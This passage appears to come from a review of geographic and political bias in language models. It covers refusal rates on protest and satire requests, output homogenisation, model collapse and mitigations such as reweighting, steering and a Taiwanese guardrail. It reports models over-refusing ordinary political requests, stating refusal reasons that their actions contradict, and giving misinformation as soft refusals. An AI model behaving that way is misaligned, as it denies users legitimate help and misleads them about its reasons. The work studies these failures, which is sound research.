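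The Board argues that such models extend foreign censorship to free countries, since all the requests came from an Australian internet address. Its example is a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China. But the flyer request began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, which suggests that the user was more likely to be in that country than in Australia. The user's safety was therefore some reason for caution. The limerick requests did not imply any location, and models generally refused them less often than the flyer requests.

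Taiwan does not fit the Board's explanation. It has strong protection for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The Board's table on Taiwan gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 per cent, but according to the text it refused none of these requests. If the table has the Gemini and DeepSeek labels the wrong way round, the two agree and the 25 per cent belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2.

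### Why would a model refuse?

Legal compliance is a plausible explanation for the Chinese models' refusals. China's rules for generative AI require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A company that faces penalties for answering too much but not for refusing too much will probably refuse more than the rules require, which would explain why the Chinese models refused even harmless criticism.

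Legal obligation is a poor explanation for refusals by American models, since no law obliges Google to refuse an Australian user who asks for a protest flyer about the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro did mention Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused, but Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, wrote every flyer. The Oversight Board also warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told users that it did not make protest material about any political leader, but then made all five flyers about Donald Trump.

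Caution about real conflicts and dangers fits the American models better. It would explain the high rates for Taiwan, which faces a military threat, and Ukraine, which is at war, though neither is known for punishing critics. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more passages related to Israel in August 2025, which they suggest may be linked to the war in Gaza. A sudden change in an existing model is more likely to come from a new policy or filter than from its pretraining text.

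According to a regression by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the American models in the country swap refused about 22 per cent of requests to organise against a government and 8 per cent of requests to organise in support of one. The Chinese models refused 66 and 54 per cent. The gap between opposition and support is similar in percentage points for both groups, but the American models were almost three times as likely to refuse help with opposition as help with support. Concern for the user's safety could explain the American pattern, but it explains less well why the Chinese models refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of a government. This looks more like avoidance of organised politics in general, although an unauthorised rally in support of the government can also be risky.

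Training text shaped by state censorship affects what models write. ABC News describes research published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. But ChatGPT answered in both languages, so this example does not show that censored text makes models refuse. If Chinese-language text were the main cause of refusals about China, the gap in refusal rates between China and other countries should be larger in Chinese than in English, but in the country swap it was smaller.

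A model trained on too few examples of what to refuse in a given language can refuse too much or too little. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to four open models in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English but only 7 per cent in Somali, and the other three models refused far fewer in Somali than in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably from English to other languages.

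The pattern can reverse with legitimate questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test with medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 2.0 per cent of questions in Zulu and 1.5 per cent in Swahili, but 0.44 per cent overall. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash none. Together, these results suggest that models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in languages with little safety data. This could explain differences between languages, but not why a model refuses an English request about Beijing and fulfils the same request about Toronto.

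### How to tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would vary the country, the language and the user's location independently. It should include repressive states other than China, as well as places that are free but under threat, such as Taiwan and Ukraine. With 50 requests, six countries, four languages, four locations and five repetitions, it would need 24,000 responses per model. This is feasible, since Lipphardt and colleagues collected over 700,000.

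Researchers could use invented countries to test whether refusals come from caution or from censored training text. They could describe a fictional kingdom as having a law against insulting the king, being at war, or neither, and ask for the same satirical poem each time. Because no censor has shaped the training text about an invented country, a model that refused only when the law was mentioned would be responding to the law. Adding that the user lives safely in Canada would test whether refusals depend on the risk to the user.

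Researchers cannot randomly assign a developer's home country, but they can investigate the cause of refusals by comparing versions of one model. If a downloaded model answers a question that the company's own service refuses, the cause is probably a filter on the service. If the refusals appear only after safety training, that training is the likely cause. To test the influence of censored text directly, researchers would have to train models that differ only in whether their training data includes it.

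A study that compares refusal rates across languages or countries has to allow for chance, because one of them will always have the highest rate. *PowerBench* (2026) compares refusals in eight languages across 22 models. It shuffles the language labels within each prompt 10,000 times to estimate how large the gap between the most and least refused languages would be if language made no difference.

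### Refusing to discuss a place or portraying it poorly

A refusal gives the user no information about a place, while a poor portrayal may give false or one-sided information. A test for one of these problems can easily miss the other. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which swapped nationalities in its prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 times on prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 times on prompts about Americans, leaving two answers about North Koreans to examine for bias and 27 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, so there was more of their output to criticise.

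Which model looks better can depend on how a score treats refusals. The bias score that Manvi and colleagues used for ratings of places falls when a model refuses more often. This makes sense for insulting questions about people's intelligence, where refusal is the best answer, but it would not for questions about a country's history.

A model can also portray a government too favourably without refusing any questions. When the Oversight Board asked DeepSeek-V3.2 about China's leaders and institutions 60 times, the model gave a yes-or-no opinion every time, and all 60 opinions were favourable. Judged only by how often it refused, the model would appear completely open. Some answers are both refusals and overly favourable portrayals. Asked about the persecution of Uyghurs, Qwen 3 replied that the Chinese government had always respected ethnic minorities, which Lipphardt and colleagues classify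 as a soft refusal in the form of misinformation.

The two problems may also have different causes. A pretraining filter that removes pages about Honduras could leave a model with little to say about the country, but it would not train the model to refuse requests about it. Refusals are more likely to come from safety training or a guardrail. Neither Lipphardt and colleagues nor the Oversight Board included a Central American country, so their tests did not measure whether chatbots refuse questions about the region as often as guardrails flagged web sentences about it.

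## How outputs converge and feed back into writing and training data

A model that never refuses a question about a country can still give nearly everyone the same answer. Its answers are usually less varied than the text it learned from, and most of this narrowing happens after pretraining. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) partly blames next-word prediction itself, on the grounds that it favours likely continuations over rare ones. This is doubtful, because pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. A well-trained model that drew its words straight from those probabilities would name a rarely mentioned country about as often as that text does.

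### How training and decoding narrow the answers

People who compare answers for preference training tend to favour text that feels familiar, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. If two travel tips are equally good, an annotator may prefer the one about Paris to the one about a town she has never heard of.

A common form of preference training aims for

new probability ∝ old probability · e^(reward / β)

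where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. Suppose annotators consider all countries equally good answers but reward familiarity, and this reward equals β times the logarithm of the old probability. The formula then squares every old probability and rescales the results. In the table's invented example, a model has to name a country. One country starts with 40 per cent of the probability, and twelve others have 5 per cent each.

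| Stage | Leading country (%) | Each of the other twelve (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 40 | 5 |
| After preference training | 84.2 | 1.3 |
| The same model at a temperature of 0.5 | 99.7 | 0.02 |

The lower temperature squares the probabilities a second time. The leading country then appears in about 997 of 1,000 answers, although no annotator thought the other twelve countries were wrong.

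In this example, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the preference training. This is harder in real models, because training changes their probabilities less evenly and a high temperature also makes nonsense more likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points out that decoding settings can only adjust the probabilities that the model has after training. This may be why a higher temperature did so little to vary GPT-5.1's default countries.

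Preference training is not the only cause of convergence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published every training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

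| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating example answers from just two other models, before preference training began. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by imitating examples from more sources, but preference training then removed much of it. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety.

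*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Liu, which found that imitation preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. The Olmo results suggest that this depends on the example answers. A few thousand examples may be enough to create a cliché. According to the same paper, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining.

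Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the narrowing remained in one programming test and 83 per cent in a test of following instructions. In creative writing, which has no correct answers, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the later models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. Someone who reads only one of the later stories cannot notice the sameness. The Think version's stories became more alike even as its vocabulary became more varied.

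### Which topics gain and which disappear

A single diversity score cannot show which topics are missing, so Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted topics in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each wording from each model, or 92,800 in total. The models included pretrained and finished versions from eight open families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and four inexpensive commercial models, such as GPT-5-Nano. The researchers sorted the solutions into 48 topics with a language model's help, and the sorting was correct in 89 per cent of the cases they checked.

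Renewable energy gained most in the finished models, while social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power declined. The commercial models mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing far more often, so the favoured solutions vary between models.

The paper describes renewable energy as almost 45 times more likely to appear in the large finished models' answers than in those of the small pretrained ones. This misreads the statistic, which is an odds ratio. If a topic appeared in 20 per cent of the pretrained models' answers, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise that to about 92 per cent, which is less than five times as often.

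Part of the change may also come from shorter answers. The prompts asked for a single sentence, and the finished models' answers tended to be more concise. A pretrained model that exceeds that limit can mention social justice as well as solar panels. But brevity cannot explain why one topic becomes more common while another disappears. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness found a similar shift, with universal basic income and retraining coming up more often and reforms of renting and pensions less often.

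Neither test covered places, but the same method would work for them. A model's pretrained and finished versions share the same pretraining text, so filtering that text cannot explain differences between them. If descriptions of Honduras lost a theme between the two versions, the later training would have to be the cause.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. Only the nationality changed in the prompt, "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

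They describe one plot that recurs across countries. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns there from the city. The community has lost touch with its traditions or is threatened by a developer or a drought. The main character organises a festival or something similar, and the community revives. In one story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the old dances because of their smartphones, and a festival brings the dances back.

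The details vary by country, often in stereotyped ways. Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and Palestinian ones almost always have an olive tree. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", while 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". The stories from these two countries would look very different on a score based on distinctive words, because such a score cannot detect a shared plot. That plot, in which the protagonist goes back home to organise a festival, isn't especially Norwegian. In the best-known Norwegian folk tales, the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins half a kingdom.

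The evidence for a single worldwide plot is weaker than the number of stories suggests. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those of many other countries, but the paper does not count how many of the 11,800 follow the plot and has no comparable set of human stories. Human writers can be formulaic too. The paper cites a *New York Times* analysis in which 40 per cent of 424 Hallmark television films had a heroine who returns to her home town. The prompt may also have contributed to the similarity, since asking for "a Norwegian story" invites national heritage in a way that asking for a story about a dentist in Oslo does not.

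Conflict is mild in these stories. The Israeli ones mostly have vague opponents such as property developers, and the Palestinian ones mention soldiers but rarely killing. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filters on the training text and later safety training both removed violent material. This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the two effects, and OpenAI has not published the training data. The paper also wrongly lists GPT-4o-mini among OpenAI's reasoning models, so its account of the model's later training is unreliable.

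### When sameness is right

There is nothing wrong with giving the same answer to every user who asks for the currency of Honduras. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types and specifies what should vary between answers for each type. The table applies five of the types to places.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
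| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer | What is the currency of Honduras? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country. | The country |
| Encyclopaedic question | What caused the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador? | The perspective, but not the facts |
| Creative writing | Write a story set in Honduras. | Plot, setting, tone and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | Where should I go on holiday? | The views and suggestions |

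The first two types can be hard to tell apart. Jain and colleagues give "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of a question with one correct answer. But Mexico has the most people and Argentina the largest area, so a model that always answered Mexico would be using one meaning of "largest" without making that clear to the user.

Twenty-two people judged whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. When language models were given a definition of meaningful difference for each type of task, their judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.90 or more. Embedding distance, which many studies of homogenisation rely on, correlated at only about 0.8. It did worst on questions with one correct answer, where different wording can look like a different answer.

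The framework compares answers to the same request, so a model that used the same five good plots for both Norway and Ghana would pass, even though its stories about the two countries were alike. A test of cultural homogenisation therefore also has to compare answers about different places.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Model output can also make people's own writing more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha used an online platform for paid research to recruit 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country since birth. They randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them.

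Each participant wrote four English texts of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. In the AI groups, a suggestion from GPT-4o of up to ten words appeared in grey whenever the writer paused, and the writer could accept it with the tab key or keep typing. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o where the writer lived. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

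On average, AI suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42 per cent in the Americans' texts. Both groups finished faster with AI, the Indians by 35 per cent and the Americans by 30 per cent, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The paper's claim that Americans benefited more is based on writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions, but a person who wants to finish an email probably cares more about the total time.

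The paper also reports that Indians had to edit suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans (63.5 against 59.4 per cent). The test treats 100 artificial resamples of the data as new observations, which makes almost any difference look significant. With 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The main results concern style:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
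| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = same direction in the embeddings) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that guesses the writer's country, all texts (%) | 90.6 | 83.5 |
| The same, emails only (%) | 82.9 | 60.0 |

The emails are the most interesting case because they contain no favourite dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality. Of the writers who used AI, 55 per cent were Indian, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right almost as often as the classifier. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indians' grammatical errors. The Indians' vocabulary was less varied than the Americans' without AI, but about as varied with it.

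Some texts written with AI had fewer specific cultural details than those written without it. One participant writing without AI described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and four days of sweets and firecrackers. A text written with AI still had lamps and fireworks but added family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. In another pair, the text written without AI described Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and date chutney, while the one written with AI mentioned "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote the two texts in each.

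The evidence that the Indians moved towards American style in particular is weaker. When GPT-4o supplies about half of everyone's text, the texts will become more alike whatever its style, and texts also became more alike within each country. To find the direction of the shift, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers with AI in one country with writers without it in the other. Indians with AI moved further towards unaided Americans (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans with AI moved towards unaided Indians (0.12). This fits a Western tilt, but the Indians also accepted more AI text, which could produce the same pattern. A third condition, with suggestions from a model that defaulted to Indian examples, would have helped separate the two explanations.

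The significance tests for similarity also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat 2,784 pairs of unaided texts as independent when only 53 people wrote them. The classifier results support the same conclusion without relying on those pairs, so a real effect on style is still the most likely explanation.

There is much weaker evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Indian participants named sushi as their favourite food in three texts written with AI and in none written without it. Indian public figures appeared in 16 of 36 texts with AI and 13 of 24 without. Christmas appeared about as often with AI (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Differences this small could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

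The experiment also does not show a change in culture over time. The participants wrote four short texts in one session, and the study did not test their writing without suggestions at a later date. Someone may accept "sushi" to finish a paid task without changing what they eat. People who use such tools every day might gradually adopt their style, or might learn to ignore suggestions that do not fit. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare their unaided writing before and after.

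### From generated text to training data

Agarwal and colleagues fear a loop in which people publish text that follows Western norms, later models train on it, and their suggestions become more Western still. Rettberg and Wigers cite the website Gathertales as an example of how such text reaches the web. It offers stories sorted by country, most of which appear to be AI-generated and have plots much like those in their study.

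*Default Lock-In* disputes the importance of this loop. It attributes the homogenising effect of writing tools to the unequal distribution of computing power, which keeps models with Western defaults economically dominant. On this account, the tools would retain these defaults even if no generated text entered a training corpus.

Researchers have studied this feedback loop mostly under the name model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the simplest case, taken from work by Shumailov and others, in which each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model. The curve narrows over the generations until it shrinks to a single point.

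Rare content is at risk because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose a country appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the country is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the next model trains only on these sentences, neither it nor its successors can learn a name that is missing from them. After ten such generations, the chance that the country has disappeared is about 84 per cent. A larger sample greatly slows this loss, so a country with millions of mentions would be unlikely to disappear by chance alone.

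The example depends on the harsh condition that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) considers a mixture of human and generated text more realistic. In experiments for *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites similar evidence that regularly adding new human data prevents it.

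*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that even when training on accumulated data prevents collapse, the resulting models perform worse than models trained on human data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a result by Dohmatob and others in which collapse persists even with mixed data. The findings disagree partly because researchers use "collapse" both for errors that keep growing and for milder damage.

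*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also drew its generated data at random from the model's probabilities, while a finished chatbot's answers are already narrowed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports that a systematic bias of this kind speeds up collapse. The earlier example with thirteen countries shows how much the mixture matters. Each new model in the example learns country frequencies from its training text, and preference training then squares the probabilities. The table gives the leading country's probability before preference training.

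| Model | Trained only on the previous model's answers (%) | Trained on 80% human text and 20% answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (human text only) | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Second | 84.2 | 48.8 |
| Third | 99.7 | 50.3 |
| Fourth | Over 99.9 | 50.5 |

With the share of human text fixed at 80 per cent, the leading country's probability settles at about 50 per cent. The other countries remain, but their combined probability falls by about a sixth. This assumes that the human text stays as varied as before. If people write with the same assistants, it would slowly become less varied too.

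So far, newer models have not become less varied in every respect. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics and grouped the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. They then calculated

D = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, so D is the effective number of different claims. Variety increased between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families. GPT-5 reached 2,621 on average, the highest score of any model, though the first 40 Google results for each topic still had 3,110. This is evidence against a collapse already under way, but it does not rule out a weaker loop, because newer models also differ in size, data and training methods. D also counts false claims.

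Models can give more varied answers without showing more local knowledge. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers reflected significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local-language ones, and no country showed the reverse. If people publish such answers, they add text about these countries that mostly repeats what English sources contain.

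None of these studies measured the whole loop for places, and neither did Schwöbel and colleagues, who warned of it in 2023. The usual measures of collapse would be poorly suited to this because a country that accounts for one sentence in 1,000 barely affects a model's average error and could vanish from its output while the average stayed level. Testing the loop would require training several generations of models on known mixtures of human and generated text and counting which facts and themes survive for each country.

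## What reduces geographic bias, and at what cost

Developers can try to reduce geographic bias by changing the training text, the model or the product built around it. What works depends partly on whether a model lacks information about a place or has it but does not use it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) points out that better ways of drawing out knowledge may help a model use what it already has, but that filling in missing information requires more data or more training.

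Comparing finished models is little help in choosing how to reduce geographic bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that careful data selection and post-training may explain why some models favour particular regions less than others do. But the models differ in both of these and in many other ways, so we cannot tell from their scores which change helped.

### Changing the training text

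The cheapest proposal, from Stranisci and colleagues, is for developers to publish each filter's word list and figures on how often it flags text about different groups. For regions, the most useful figure would be the share of pages mentioning each region that the filter removes. If a filter removed 8 per cent of the pages about Honduras and 2 per cent of those about Denmark, the developer could read a sample of the removed pages and decide whether to change the word list.

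Publishing these removal rates does not restore any deleted text, and it could do harm if developers tried to make the rates equal across countries. Even a filter that makes no mistakes can have unequal rates, and equalising them would mean keeping spam about one country or deleting good pages about another. The share of removed pages that local readers would have kept is a better guide to a filter's bias.

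Loosening a filter can let in harmful text, and experiments by Longpre and colleagues showed that toxicity filters make models less toxic. Existing filters already miss a good deal of it. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, all four filters passed 2,948 sentences that the guardrail MD-Judge flagged as toxic or unfair, although some of those flags may be wrong.

Developers can also give text about a neglected country more weight. If a country accounts for a share s of all country mentions and the model sees its pages w times as often, the new share is roughly

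ws / (1 + (w − 1)s)

If pages about a country make up 1 per cent of the training data and each is included four times, their share rises to 3.9 per cent. This should make the model name the country more often, and repetition may help it remember what the pages contain. But the extra copies add no facts, so filling gaps in the data requires new text, such as local newspapers or the tables in official reports.

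A third option is to label the text by place, as *MAPLE* does, which helps a model keep places apart but adds no text about any of them. The labels lowered perplexity on news from every continent tested. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 25 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Even with labels, a model trained on all the continents predicted each continent's news worse than a model trained on that continent alone, because it had to fit them all into the same number of parameters.

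Stranisci and colleagues also recommend data sovereignty, the principle that communities should control the collection and use of data about them. They did not test how this would affect a model. Control over data and better coverage are both reasonable aims, but they can conflict. A community might supply material that crawlers cannot reach, or it might refuse to let companies use its texts, which could make the model's portrayal of it less detailed.

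### Fine-tuning against erasure

Schwöbel and colleagues tried to correct an already pretrained model, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), by training it further with their erasure score as the penalty. The training prompts were phrases such as "I live in", and the reference was again each country's share of English speakers.

The training ran for five epochs (passes through the prompts) and updated only the model's bias terms. These are constants that a neural network adds at each step of its calculation, and they make up a small part of its parameters. Schwöbel and colleagues expected updating only these terms to work well because the model had to learn the same country probabilities for every prompt. They left the other parameters unchanged to protect the model's general ability.

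On prompts held back from training, the average erasure score fell from 0.61 to 0.007. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24.7 to 25.9, or about 5 per cent. The method also worked on prompts with new pronouns. Erasure fell less when the verbs were new, for example when "reside in" appeared only in the test.

The probabilities can differ from the population even when the score is near zero. The penalty ignores a country once its reference share is less than three times its probability, so a country could still receive only 40 per cent of its share. Penalising every difference instead raised perplexity by almost 20 per cent. Adjusting only the temperature barely reduced erasure on the training prompts, from 0.572 to 0.564.

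Fine-tuning a model so that its completions of "I live in" match population shares would probably do little for stories or advice. When a user asks for a story set in Kampala, they have already chosen the place, and the quality depends on what the model knows about it. The fine-tuning teaches the model no facts about Uganda, so the model might only go from omitting the country to simplifying it. Population is also a poor guide for travel advice.

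The effect is also weaker with new verbs, such as "reside in" instead of "live in", so it may not carry over to requests that resemble neither phrase. The method would be more useful for a company that generates thousands of fictional customers and needs a realistic spread of home countries.

### Training on people's own answers

A more recent method trains models to vary their answers as much as people do. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four versions of Gemma and Qwen, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to two American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

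They measured variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, a measure researchers also use for default countries. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the people surveyed. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective answers as people do.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1 on every survey. Models can also be too varied. On programming tasks, where the researchers compared the structure of solutions, the ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the high and low ones towards 1.

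Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the people's answers. A model that has learned the answers well enough must therefore have about the right variety. The limit is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1, which is the difference in collision probability between five equally likely answers and ten.

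A model's answers can vary as much as people's do and still be wrong. If 70 per cent of people answer yes and 30 per cent answer no, C is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that answers no 70 per cent of the time has the same C, so R is 1 even though the model has reversed the majority. The training pushes the model towards people's actual answers, but anyone who checks only R could miss such an error.

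The method also needs a large sample of real answers. Surveys provide this for questions about values, but a developer who wanted a model's stories about Chad to vary the way human-written stories do would first have to collect many stories by Chadian writers. Later preference training could narrow the answers again. Fine-tuning for one group may also change the answers for others, so *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines both the personas its training targeted and those it did not.

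### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt is cheaper than retraining the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes verbalised sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is meant to get around preference training's tendency to narrow the range of answers.

Verbalised sampling may be no better than asking for a long list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions. It covered 93 per cent of the possible answers with a plain list and 87 per cent with verbalised sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 per cent with a list and 94 per cent with verbalised sampling. With only ten answers, both methods covered about half. Lists suit people who want options, but someone who wants one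 story benefits only if the application draws it from a list in the background.

Raising the temperature is simpler still, but Liu, Janowicz and colleagues warn that the extra variety may cost accuracy.

Models that give more answers to a question can also give more American ones. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions offered more answers per question than their pretrained versions, and that this increase correlated with the rise in American bias (r = 0.95). When a user asked one model in Korean for the international phone code, it gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan.

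Part of this correlation arises because the measure counts the American answer wherever it appears in a response. A response listing every country's answer would score about 0.74, far above the 0.42 of Grok 4, the most biased model in the study. Still, the Korean example shows that a request for variety doesn't specify which countries to include, and a model may choose the one it usually favours.

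Forced variety can also make an answer false. Kiden and colleagues recall that Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers because it enforced diversity regardless of what the user had asked for. A system would make a milder version of this mistake if it added one African city to every list of recommendations without checking whether it suited the request. Users would see more places, but some of the additions would be useless.

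### Steering a model towards a place

Some researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the activity for prompts that state a location, such as "I live in Turkey", with the activity for prompts that do not. The difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector, and adding it to the model's activity makes answers to other questions more local. Vectors from English prompts also worked in other languages, and vectors from one task worked on others.

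The steering results are good evidence that models hold local knowledge they do not use by default. In the 2026 steering study, Gemma-2-9B's steered answers won 48 per cent of comparisons for cultural faithfulness against answers to prompts that named the culture. The paper reports this as a clear improvement, presumably because many of the other comparisons were ties. Steering also helped when the prompt already named the culture.

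Steering requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. It also cannot supply facts that the model never learned, such as the Nigerian statistics in *NaijaFacts*. Steering a model more strongly towards "Swiss" could produce more clichés, such as fondue and chalets, so tests of steering should measure clichés as well as local detail.

### A guardrail for Taiwan

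Guardrails can misclassify text when their training does not cover how people in a place write. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwan. They collected 18,134 prompts from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Automatic tools selected likely problem cases, and at least two people labelled each one. To get more unsafe examples, the researchers used an uncensored model to turn harmless prompts into harmful ones, and people checked the results.

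Training used 16,267 of the prompts and a single graphics processor. The table compares the two models on 665 other prompts from the same collection. The F1 score is high only if a guardrail catches most unsafe prompts and most of its flags are correct.

| Result | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts missed (of 133) | 58 | 8 |
| Safe prompts flagged (of 532) | 14 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |

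TWGuard caught more harmful prompts than Llama Guard and blocked fewer harmless ones. About 69 per cent of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed used a mock-question format typical of Taiwanese internet slang. One missed post asked how many years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry.

The test probably overstates TWGuard's performance, because the test prompts came from the same sources and followed the same labelling rules as the training data. The forum also supplied 621 of the 669 human-written unsafe prompts. If most of the safe ones came from chatbot conversations, the model could partly have learned to recognise the forum's style. But TWGuard also beat Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a separate collection of real prompts (0.645 against 0.538), so it learned more than the forum's style.

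The comparison with Qwen3Guard shows that a guardrail can apply one region's political sensitivities to another. When "controversial" verdicts were counted as unsafe, Qwen3Guard flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which Chu and colleagues consider ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan.

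The same method could also introduce censorship. A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 prompts reached an F1 of 0.956, although it flagged about nine safe prompts instead of one. Needing so little data helps small language communities, but it would also help a government that wanted a guardrail to treat criticism of the king as unsafe. Publishing the labelling rules and examples would at least let outsiders see what a regional guardrail blocks.

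Even a good regional guardrail does not change the model behind it. TWGuard, for example, checks only what users write, so it cannot stop a chatbot from describing Taiwan in clichés.

### Showing the revised prompt and withholding the location

Image services could show users the revised prompt and let them edit or reject it. For example, someone who asked for an Australian politician could delete a koala that the rewriting step had added. Showing the revised prompt would also help researchers and developers find the source of a cliché. Urman and colleagues point out that changing the image model may achieve little if the rewriting step adds the stereotype.

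Turning off prompt revision would not remove every stereotype, because image models add some of their own. Users would also have to supply the missing detail themselves, and many who type three-word prompts may not want to.

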